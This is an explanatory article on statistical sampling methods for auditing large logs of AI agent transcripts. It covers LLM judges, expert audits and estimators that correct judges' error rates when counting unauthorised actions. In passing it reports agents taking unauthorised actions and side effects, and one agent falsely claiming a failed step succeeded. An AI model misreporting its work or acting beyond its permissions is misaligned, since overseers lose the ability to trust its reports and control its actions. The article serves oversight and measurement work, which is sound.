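# Sampling large AI agent logs for audit: how to get unbiased estimates when most transcripts cannot be stored or graded

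## Large agent logs and the basics of sampling them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reading the result and choosing its next step. A transcript is the record of one such run. Developers, their customers and government testers study transcripts to learn how often agents succeed and how often they act without permission. Organisations that use agents heavily have far more transcripts than their experts can read, and some have more than they want to keep.

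Survey statisticians faced a similar difficulty with censuses, and one of their solutions, two-phase (or double) sampling, also applies to agent logs. They take a quick measurement on many units and a slow, reliable one on a random subsample, then use the second to correct the first. With agent logs, the quick measurement comes from a judge, a language model that gives each transcript a fallible verdict. The slow one is a reference label, the careful verdict of an expert or an executed test, which the analysis treats as correct. The randomly chosen transcripts that receive reference labels make up the audit.

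### What a transcript contains

A transcript typically includes the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and their outputs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, also count the model's reasoning, where it is visible, and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. Permissions are often missing. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems can preserve rich operational detail but less complete information on what the agent was allowed to do. An auditor cannot call an action unauthorised without a record of what was authorised.

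Agent logs vary widely in length. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 252,557 sessions from two agent programs over six weeks. Sessions in Claude Code, a coding agent, averaged 52.4 tool calls and ended with an average of 62,309 tokens in the model's context (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Sessions in OpenClaw, a general assistant, averaged 22.2 calls and 43,020 tokens. Some runs are much longer than average. The 1,243 failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) have a mean length of 65,100 tokens and a median of 39,400, but a tenth of them exceed 152,000 and the longest reaches 476,600. Tool output makes up about three-quarters of the text in these runs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run in which an agent set out to write a machine-learning paper. The run used almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the work of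 the 79 sub-agents to which the agent delegated tasks.

The number of transcripts also grows. One early study of cybersecurity tests at the AI Security Institute produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a monitoring system inside OpenAI went through tens of millions of coding-agent runs in five months.

### Storing, judging and grading

These volumes create three costs, which behave differently and call for different economies.

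The first burden is storage. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents leave on disk. In a deployed system that prepares supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 kilobytes, while the top tenth left more than 81 megabytes each. The system had accumulated about 56 gigabytes over roughly a thousand rounds of work, so 100,000 rounds at that average would fill 5.6 terabytes. Much of this is avoidable. When Yu and colleagues replayed the same run through several agent frameworks, the stored size differed by a factor of 6.7. Storing each distinct piece of content only once shrank the files by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and every restoration test still passed. Even after deduplication, stored transcripts fall under rules on retention and deletion.

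Using a language model as a judge costs money for every transcript it grades. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 305 runs by agents that operate a desktop computer, at an average of 144,566 input tokens per run. Grading all 305 runs cost between $9.53 and $249.60, or roughly 3 to 82 cents a run, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier judge built on OpenAI's o1 model cost an average of $1.80 per transcript on a different collection.

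Min and colleagues consider it too costly to have a model read every session. Whether it is too costly depends on the model and the number of questions. One pass over their 252,557 sessions would cost about $12,600 at five cents a session, or about $207,000 at 82 cents. Questions added later would require another pass.

Expert grading takes the most work. Annotators in the desktop study by Wang and colleagues labelled every step, which took 5 to 20 hours per task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 person-hours. Coarser questions take less time. Ma and colleagues calculated that, of two earlier collections of labelled transcripts, TRAIL took about 115 person-minutes per transcript, or $38 at $20 an hour, and Who&When took 84.3 person-hours for 184 transcripts, or about 27 minutes each. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked data scientists only to check errors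 that a judge had already pointed out, which still took 20 to 30 minutes per transcript. At half an hour each, 100,000 transcripts would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

### A running example

Suppose a log contains 100,000 transcripts, one per run. A judge reads all of them and flags 3,000 for unauthorised actions. Of those, 1,200 are true cases. The judge misses another 485 true cases among the 97,000 transcripts it doesn't flag.

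| Judge's verdict | Transcripts | True cases | Share of true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 97,000 | 485 | 0.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,685 | 1.685% |

In practice, nobody can see the last two columns. The judge's estimated rate is 3.0%, but the true rate is 1.685%, because the judge's 1,800 false alarms outnumber the 485 cases it misses.

A judge call costs $0.05, about what the smallest model in the desktop study cost at its highest reasoning setting. An expert audit costs $50, for half an hour of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. Grading the whole log would therefore cost $5,000 with the judge and $5 million with experts.

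### Population, unit and target

The population is the full set of things the auditors want to describe, here the 100,000 transcripts. Each member is a unit.

The measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the unit being counted. In the example the unit is the run, but it could be the session, which may hold several tasks (users typed an average of 5.8 messages per Claude Code session in the data of Min and colleagues), or the single action. Suppose every run in the example contains 50 tool calls and each of the 1,685 bad runs contains exactly one unauthorised call. Then 1.685% of runs are bad, but only 0.034% of actions are. Both figures are correct, but a reader who confuses them will be wrong by a factor of 50.

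Some problems also extend beyond a single unit. The log-analysis survey by Wang and colleagues cites work in which private data leaked through messages between agents while the final output looked clean, so an auditor who graded only final outputs would have missed the leak.

The target quantity is the number that a full expert review would produce. Write yᵢ = 1 if the reference label for transcript i would find an unauthorised action, and yᵢ = 0 if it would not. With N transcripts in the population, the target here is the prevalence, the share of transcripts that contain the behaviour:

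p = (1/N) Σ yᵢ = 1,685 / 100,000 = 0.01685

To estimate it, the auditors take a probability sample, in which a chance mechanism picks the transcripts and each transcript has a known probability above zero of entering the audit. We call this probability the transcript's audit probability, πᵢ. In a simple random sample of n transcripts, every set of n is equally likely, so πᵢ = n/N for every transcript.

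If we repeated the draw many times on the same log and computed an estimate each time, the estimates would vary. Bias is the difference between their average and the true value, and an estimator with zero bias is called design-unbiased. Variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it gives the typical distance in the same units as the estimate. These definitions treat the transcripts and their labels as fixed and only the draw as random, so they require no theory of how agents behave or how judges err.

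### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

The basic design-unbiased estimator carries the names of Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who derived it in 1952, though the historical survey *Sample survey theory and methods* notes that Narain had proposed it a year earlier. It divides each audited label by that transcript's audit probability, adds up the results and divides by N:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the audited transcripts

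A transcript with an audit probability of 0.01 counts as 100 transcripts, itself and 99 unaudited ones, while one with a probability of 0.5 counts as two.

The proof that this is unbiased needs one extra symbol. Let Iᵢ equal 1 if transcript i enters the audit and 0 if it does not, so that the average of Iᵢ over repeated draws, written E[Iᵢ], is πᵢ. With every sum now running over all N transcripts:

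1. p̂ = (1/N) Σ Iᵢ yᵢ/πᵢ, because transcripts outside the audit contribute zero.
2. E[p̂] = (1/N) Σ E[Iᵢ] yᵢ/πᵢ, because only the Iᵢ vary from draw to draw.
3. E[p̂] = (1/N) Σ πᵢ yᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ = p.

The audit probabilities cancel in the last line as long as none of them is zero. They may differ between transcripts and may depend on the judge's verdict.

Dividing by π matters when transcripts have different probabilities of selection. Suppose the auditors draw 300 of the 3,000 flagged transcripts (π = 0.1) and 970 of the 97,000 unflagged ones (π = 0.01). On average they will find 120 true cases in the first group and 4.85 in the second. The raw share of true cases is 124.85 out of 1,270, or 9.8%, which is nearly six times too high because flagged transcripts are over-represented. Dividing each group's count by its π gives 120 × 10 + 4.85 × 100 = 1,685, which is the true total.

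### A simple random audit of 1,000

When all audit probabilities equal n/N, the weights are all the same and the estimator reduces to the share of true cases in the audit. If the auditors draw 1,000 transcripts at random and find 17 true cases, they estimate 1.7%. The standard error is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.01685 × 0.98315 / 1,000) = 0.0041

or 0.41 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.9% to 2.5%. This audit costs $50,000 and rests on about 17 true cases, which is a meagre return.

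The audit's estimate is still better than the judge's raw count. The judge graded every transcript, so its 3.0% has no sampling error, but it is off by 1.3 percentage points, more than three times the audit's standard error. Running the same judge on ten times as many transcripts of the same kind would not reduce that gap. Auditing more transcripts does reduce the standard error, but halving it takes about four times as many audits, which would cost $200,000.

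The size of the log has little effect on the standard error. The exact formula includes a finite population correction, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), because the auditors never draw the same transcript twice. Here the correction is 0.995, which lowers the standard error from 0.407 to 0.405 points. An audit of 1,000 transcripts from a log of ten million would have a standard error of 0.407 points at the same prevalence. Auditing very large logs is feasible only because precision depends mainly on the sample size and very little on the sampling fraction, which survey statisticians had recognised by the 1930s.

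### Hand-picked and judge-picked transcripts

Some early survey statisticians preferred purposive selection to random sampling, choosing units so that the sample matched the population on totals that were already known. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper did much to end this practice. As *Sample survey theory and methods* recounts, Neyman showed that random sampling within groups was preferable to the balanced samples of the day. He also showed that large enough random samples give confidence intervals with a guaranteed error rate "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, credit the paper with a pivotal role in turning the mathematics into working plans for large surveys.

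The old objection applies to agent logs. If an experienced reviewer picks 1,000 transcripts that look typical, nobody knows the probability that any given transcript was selected, so we can't divide yᵢ by that probability as the estimator requires. The reviewer's sample may happen to give an estimate closer to the truth than a random sample would, but we can't tell whether it does from the sample itself, and we can't calculate a standard error for the estimate.

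Letting the judge pick is worse in one respect, because every unflagged transcript then has a known audit probability of zero. Suppose the auditors in the example pay $150,000 to have all 3,000 flagged transcripts graded and find 1,200 true cases. Dividing 1,200 by the size of the log gives 1.2%, which is a valid lower bound but misses 485 cases. Dividing by the number of audited transcripts gives 40%, which is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, not the rate of cases in the log. The audit would yield the same 1,200 cases however many the judge missed, so it cannot be used to estimate the number missed.

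*Counsel* used a judge-picked set. Pisupati and colleagues had annotators review only transcripts in which a judge had flagged at least one error, because reading the others would have meant doing the judge's work from scratch. They state that this favours precision over recall. Annotators accepted the location of about 88% of the errors flagged by the strongest judge, which is useful to know for anyone who acts on such flags, but no reanalysis of the same labels can show how many errors the judges missed.

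Picking transcripts by hand is still useful for getting to know a log. Dubois and colleagues recommend it for this purpose and suggest looking at, for example, runs that hit a token limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. To check an automated detector, they advise reviewers to also sample the cases it did not flag. In the running example, that means spending some of the $50 audits on the 97,000 unflagged transcripts, where 199 out of every 200 will contain nothing the audit is looking for.

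## How automatic judges and expert graders make errors

In the running example, the judge's grades give a rate of 3.0%, but the true rate is 1.685%. If the auditors knew the judge's false positive and false negative rates, they could calculate the true rate from the judge's rate without grading another transcript. Epidemiologists do this with imperfect medical tests. The algebra takes three lines, but auditors rarely know the error rates precisely enough to use it, and those rates change from one set of transcripts to the next.

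### Sensitivity, specificity and the Youden index

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. In the running example, the judge flags 1,200 of the 1,685 true cases, a sensitivity of 71.2%. It leaves 96,515 of the 98,315 non-cases unflagged, a specificity of 98.2%. Because non-cases outnumber cases by 58 to 1, even an error rate of 1.8% among them produces 1,800 false alarms.

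Neither figure means much alone, since a judge that flags every transcript has a sensitivity of 100%. The Youden index combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This equals the share of cases flagged minus the share of non-cases flagged. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that flags at random scores 0, and the judge in the example scores 0.694.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading sensitivity can be. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It can't have detected the faults, because its input was identical for the faulty run and the clean one. It flagged the clean runs just as often, so its Youden index was zero. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each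 step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Write q for the judged rate (the share of transcripts the judge flags), p for the true rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from the cases the judge catches and the non-cases it flags by mistake, so:

1. q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)
2. q + Sp − 1 = p(Se + Sp − 1)
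3. p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The last line is the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It is undefined for a judge that flags at random, because its denominator, the Youden index, is then zero. With the true error rates of the running example, the correction gives (0.03 + 0.98169 − 1) / 0.69386 = 1.685%.

In practice the auditors have to estimate the error rates, and a small error in specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If they assume a specificity of 99% instead of 98.2%, the corrected rate is 2.85%. If they assume 97%, it is zero, and at 96% it is −1.5%, which is impossible. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 60% or 80% instead of 71.2% gives 2.0% or 1.5%. The difference is due to low prevalence. One percentage point of specificity corresponds to 983 false alarms, more than half the number of true cases in the log, while one point of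 sensitivity corresponds to about 17 cases.

A medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% (208 of 221 infected people) and its specificity at 96.9% (31 of 32 uninfected people). The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. One more false positive among them would have made the estimate negative.

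A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty about the error rates. Rogan and Gladen proposed one that does, but it performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a later interval by Lang and Reiczigel. Suppose the judge has read n transcripts and the auditors also hold calibration labels, meaning reference labels for m₁ true cases and m₀ non-cases that the judge has graded too. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

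[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

The first term nearly vanishes when the judge grades a large log. The other two depend on the calibration labels. A weak judge inflates all three because they are divided by J², which is then small. To make the interval reliable with small samples, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration group, and about two flagged and two unflagged transcripts to the judged set. They then shift the interval's centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 200 calibration labels and 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. Their 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate tested, while an interval around the raw judged rate almost never contained it.

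A valid interval can still be wide. Suppose the auditors use the simple random audit of 1,000 transcripts to calibrate the judge. They find 17 true cases, 12 of which the judge flagged, and 983 non-cases, 18 of which it flagged. The corrected rate is 1.7%, and the interval of Lee and colleagues runs from 0.4% to 3.1%. The same 1,000 labels without any judge gave a narrower interval, from 0.9% to 2.5%. Adding the judge made the estimate less precise because the correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores what they show directly about how common the cases are.

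Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats plain grading, assuming many labels and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. At a true rate of 50%, sensitivity and specificity must both reach 85.4%. Applying their formula to a true rate of 1.685% raises that threshold to 98.4%.

### What judges get wrong in agent transcripts

Few judges come close to that. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 transcripts from four agents working on websites. For each transcript, six experts recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated actions in a loop. The researchers then asked language-model judges the same questions. A positive verdict here means success, so sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the judge marks as successful.

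None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. Often the judge had accepted the agent's own account. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another put a box of cereal in the shopping cart but never bought it, and the judge credited the agent with the purchase.

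The results for side effects are more worrying for an audit of misbehaviour. A judge built on GPT-4o mini caught between 32% and 76% of side effects, depending on how the researchers presented the web page, but only about 7% of its flags were correct.

Those judges are now old, and newer models can be more accurate. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, reached 90.9% accuracy on 931 transcripts of agents operating a phone, using a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots per run. But newer models can still make many errors. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge code patches from 35 coding agents, showing them the issue and the patch but no test results. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failing patches, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66%.

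Errors also depend on the transcript. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of the AgentRewardBench data that split the transcripts into thirds by length:

| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they note that it does not show that length alone caused the decline. The longest third includes runs that hit a step limit, which may be hard to judge for other reasons. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a smaller decline on a different task, grading individual steps. Accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points on the longest quarter of transcripts, and accuracy at locating the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. One Gemini model lost relatively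 little accuracy when it reasoned before answering.

### Reusing error rates on other transcripts

Developers often measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on a labelled set, and then reuse them for every agent. Ameur and colleagues derived the error this causes, which they call transport bias. Let s₀ and t₀ be the sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set, and s and t the judge's average rates on the agent under study. The judged rate for that agent is p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t). Putting this into the Rogan-Gladen formula with s₀ and t₀, and subtracting the true rate p, leaves

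bias = [ p(s − s₀) + (1 − p)(t₀ − t) ] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

This is the bias that remains with unlimited data. In the earlier mistake about specificity, for example, if the calibration set gave 99% and the true specificity for the log is 98.2%, the formula gives a bias of 1.16 points, the difference between 1.685% and 2.85%.

The theorem assumes that two transcripts with the same relevant features and the same reference label have the same chance of being flagged, whichever agent produced them. Bias still arises when agents produce different mixes of transcripts. Suppose two agents each succeed on half their tasks, and a judge passes 84% of successes in short transcripts and 18% in long ones, like the AER judge. It also wrongly passes 10% of failures. Four-fifths of the first agent's successes are short, against one-fifth of the second's. The judge will pass 40% of the first agent's runs and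 21% of the second's. If the calibration set had equal numbers of short and long successes, the correction turns these figures into 74% and 26%, more than doubling the apparent gap between two equally good agents.

Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote does not reliably help, because it can increase or reduce the judge's bias. Ameur and colleagues note that voting makes the judge more accurate on the kinds of transcript it already grades correctly more than half the time, and less accurate on the kinds it gets wrong more than half the time.

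To measure the effect, they built a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents and ran it 250 times. They gave the Rogan-Gladen correction the exact error rates of the calibration set, so that any remaining error would come from applying those rates to each agent's transcripts. The bias reached 0.245 for the worst-affected agent, equivalent to reporting a 50% success rate as 74.5% or 25.5%. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction did not rank the four agents correctly in any of the 250 runs. An estimator called AIPW, which combined the judge's verdicts with reference labels for a random sample of each agent's own transcripts, kept the bias below 0.003, and its intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time.

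Lee and colleagues defend the correction by arguing that it remains valid when the true rate changes between the calibration set and the new transcripts. This is correct as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they consider plausible when evaluators use the same judge and prompt throughout. The AgentRewardBench figures are evidence against that assumption. Li found that one fixed GPT-4o judge wrongly accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which of four agents had produced them, and error rates can also shift between versions of a single agent.

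Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as length may affect the judge, and they suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. Ameur and colleagues tested the limits of this approach by dividing transcripts into 48 cells, based on four levels of length, four task families and three levels of tool use. They used a cell's own error rates if it had at least five calibration labels for successes and five for failures, and otherwise used pooled error rates.

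| Calibration labels | Target transcripts in usable cells | Average error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

Auditing a random 12% of the target transcripts instead gave an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. The paper does not state the number of target transcripts, so the number of labels this audit used is unknown.

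Fine cells would be impractical in the running example. Finding five true cases in each of 48 cells would require at least 240 cases. At a prevalence of 1.685%, the auditors would have to grade about 14,200 random transcripts to find that many, at a cost of about $712,000. They would have to grade more if the cases were spread unevenly over the cells.

Where there are no calibration labels, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range. In one of their examples, a fifth of the target transcripts fell outside the calibrated region, so the success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates for short transcripts to the long ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, outside that range.

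### Errors in the reference labels

A random audit avoids transport bias because it measures the judge's errors on a sample of the same transcripts the estimate covers. It still relies on reference labels from experts and tests, which are sometimes wrong too.

Experts disagree most when the question is vague. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators chose the same helpfulness score on a four-point scale only 49.6% of the time, but they agreed on 98.6% of flags for tool misuse. In AgentRewardBench, two experts gave the same verdict on an agent's success 89.3% of the time, and the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues reports 88.4%. Safety verdicts can be harder. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether an agent had respected the limits on its authority in 128 of 160 transcripts, or 80.0%. A GPT-5.4 judge agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time, almost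 as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes.

High agreement about a rare behaviour proves little by itself, because graders can reach it by chance. Two graders who each flagged 1.685% of transcripts at random would agree on 96.7% of them, nearly always because neither had flagged the transcript. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. Li gives a kappa of 0.78 for the AgentRewardBench transcripts that two experts graded.

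Executed tests can be too lenient or too strict, even though they look more objective. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues in which tests decide whether an agent's patch works. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that a project called SWE-ABS wrote stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (20%) that had passed the original ones. These rejections changed the rank of all 30 leading submissions, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026).

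Overly strict tests fail correct work. In one task described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The official solution removes the suffix, which the instructions don't mention. Some of the automatic checks in AgentRewardBench required an exact phrase and rejected the right answer when it appeared inside a full sentence. Overall, the checks recognised only 55.9% of the successes that experts found. On one group of websites, they put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 25.6%, while experts put it at 42.3%.

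Tests can mislabel both correct and incorrect patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 test-based labels against written rules. Eight patches labelled incorrect were actually correct, mostly because a test required an unstated detail such as a helper function's name, and three labelled correct were actually incorrect. The sample deliberately included patches on which the old and new tests disagreed, so 11 in 90 probably overstates the error rate for ordinary patches.

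Li's study suggests that label errors cluster where the judge and the tests disagree. A separate model, GPT-5.5, reviewed 489 patches without access to the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disagreed with the tests on 23.4% of the patches that failed them but were accepted by most judges, and on 49.1% of the patches that passed but were rejected by most judges. Where the judges unanimously agreed with the tests, it disagreed on only 2.9%. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, so these figures are only indicative. If they are roughly right, some of what an audit records as judge error is test error.

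Sometimes the judge and the reference label use different criteria. Li also had judges grade customer-service conversations and compared their grades with a check of the final database. Under the written policy, agents were not allowed to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but the database check ignores this rule. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of one agent's conversations that had passed the database check, and nearly a third of its explanations cited the rule. These rejections would count as judge errors in an audit of completed tasks, but an auditor counting policy violations would want to look into them.

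### Grading part of the audit twice

A second expert grader shows how often graders disagree, but not which one is right. Taking the majority label does not solve this, because graders tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult items. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose applying two-phase sampling a second time, inside the audit. Two graders label every audited transcript, and a more careful adjudicator then rules on a random subset selected with known probabilities. The adjudicator's rulings correct the graders' labels, which in turn correct the judge.

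Suppose the two graders agree on 960 of the 1,000 audited transcripts and disagree on 40. The adjudicator could review a random half of the disagreements and a random tenth of the agreements, for a total of 116 transcripts. Each agreed label that the adjudicator overturns then counts as ten. Reviewing only the disagreements would be cheaper, but it would miss every mistake that both graders made. At $50 a review, adjudication adds $5,800, compared with $50,000 for the second grader.

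Chew and Williams tested this on simulated data with a true rate of about 43%, in three scenarios of increasing difficulty. When they treated the graders' majority label as correct, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 82%, 57% and 43% of the time. With partial adjudication, they contained it 94% to 95% of the time. Compared with using the adjudicator's labels alone, their method reduced the typical error by 19% and 12% in the first two scenarios, but by only 1% in the hardest, where the graders were too unreliable to add much. A small pilot can show whether a second grader is worth paying for.

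The method assumes that the adjudicator is right. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) offers an alternative that needs several human labels per item but allows any of them to be wrong. However, it relies on statistical assumptions about the graders' errors that random sampling cannot guarantee.

A random audit gives an unbiased estimate of the average reference label, which may differ from the true rate. Suppose that 1.685% of transcripts contain an unauthorised action, but the experts who assign the reference labels miss a tenth of these cases and wrongly find a violation in one of every 200 clean transcripts. The reference labels then average 2.0%, and the audit's estimates will centre on that figure no matter how many transcripts the experts grade.

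## Correcting judge verdicts with a random audit

Auditors can use a random audit to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They can also use it to estimate directly how far off the judge's count is in the log under study, then correct the count by that amount. This correction requires no assumption about how the judge errs. Survey statisticians worked out most of the theory decades before language models existed.

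### From food budgets to fallible classifiers

*Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* (Kuusela, 2011) recounts a problem that Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox put to Jerzy Neyman in 1937, and that he could not solve on the spot. The problem concerned a survey of what families in a district spend on food. Collecting this information required a long interview by a trained interviewer, so the budget covered few families. Other facts correlated with food spending cost much less to collect.

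Neyman's 1938 paper proposed a two-step survey. The first step is to collect the cheap information from a large random sample of families and use it to sort them into groups. The second is to interview a random sample from each group. Neyman also showed that this method can do worse than spending the whole budget on interviews with a simple random sample.

In 1970, Aaron Tenenbein treated the special case that matches a judge and an expert, in which one device classifies units cheaply but sometimes wrongly and another is always right but expensive. Bross had shown in 1954 that conventional methods can be seriously biased when some units are misclassified, according to *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013). That paper also describes a later example from the US National Agricultural Statistics Service, which had assumed that its June survey never misclassified farms as non-farms. In 2007,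 the survey's estimate of the number of farms differed from that year's agricultural census by more than sampling error could explain.

### Tenenbein's estimator

The cheap device classifies all N units, and the correct one classifies a simple random subsample of n. Write q for the share of all transcripts that the judge flags, a for the share of true cases among the audited transcripts it flagged, and b for the share among the audited transcripts it did not flag. Tenenbein's estimator is

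p̂ = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose the audit of 1,000 transcripts includes 35 flagged ones, 14 of them true cases, and 965 unflagged ones, 5 of them true cases. The raw share of true cases is 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%. But the judge flagged 3.0% of the log and 3.5% of the audit, so flagged transcripts are slightly overrepresented in the audit. Tenenbein's estimator corrects for this by weighting the rate of true cases in each group by that group's share of the log, which gives 0.03 × 14/35 + 0.97 × 5/965 = 1.70%.

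The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the share of true cases that the judge flags, whereas Tenenbein's estimator uses the share of flagged transcripts that are true cases. The second share depends on how common the behaviour is, so it cannot be carried over to another log. The estimator only needs its value for the current log, which a random audit measures. Tenenbein's estimator is also more precise with the same number of labels. With 1,000 audits in the running example, its standard error is about 0.35 percentage points, compared with about 0.67 from the variance formula for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

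The precision depends on what Tenenbein called the reliability coefficient, K. It is the squared correlation between the cheap classification and the correct one, and it can be written in terms of the Youden index J:

K = p(1 − p)·J² / (q(1 − q))

The variance of the estimator in large samples is

p(1 − p)·[ (1 − K)/n + K/N ]

Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, interprets formulas of this kind as weighted averages. A perfect judge has K = 1, and the estimate is as precise as if experts had graded all N transcripts. If K = 0, the estimate is only as precise as one based on the n expert labels alone. The judge in the example has K = 0.274, even though 97.7% of its verdicts are correct. Most of those correct verdicts are for transcripts in which nothing happened.

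Erdem added a second fallible classifier between the first one and the correct one. The design was meant for land surveys: satellite images for the whole area, aerial photographs for part of it and ground checks for a few places. This adds a third term to the variance, K₁/n₁, where n₁ is the number of units the middle classifier covers and K₁ is the additional share of the variance it explains. If a stronger judge reads 10,000 of the transcripts and K₁ is 0.3, the standard error with 1,000 expert audits falls from 0.35 to 0.28 points. Erdem's formulas for the weights assume that the two classifiers err independently. That is doubtful for two language models reading the same transcript, and shared errors would make K₁ smaller.

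Tenenbein also assumed that the expensive classifier is never wrong. Johnson and Kotz (1986), in *Estimation from Binomial Data with Classifiers of Known and Unknown Imperfections*, allowed it to make errors at known rates. For the fallible experts described earlier, whose labels average 2.0%, applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with their true error rates brings the estimate back to 1.685%. Johnson and Kotz warn that wrong values for these rates bias the estimate, as they do when auditors apply the formula to a judge.

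### The difference estimator

Many judges return a score instead of a yes or no, and for them a more general formula is convenient. Let fᵢ be the judge's verdict on transcript i, with fᵢ = 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise in the running example. The difference estimator takes the judge's average over all transcripts and adds the average error found in the audit:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum runs over the whole log and the second over the audit. The proof uses the indicator Iᵢ from the Horvitz-Thompson proof, whose average is n/N here, and again lets every sum run over the whole log:

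1. p̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ Iᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)
2. E[p̂] = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n)·(n/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)
3. E[p̂] = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/N) Σ yᵢ − (1/N) Σ fᵢ = p

The judge's verdicts cancel on average, so the estimator is design-unbiased however bad the judge is. A judge that flagged 3% of transcripts at random would still give the correct estimate on average, though the standard error with 1,000 audits would be 0.68 percentage points. A judge that flagged every transcript would make the estimate no worse than using the audit alone, because correcting for its average error in the audit would leave exactly the audit's share of true cases.

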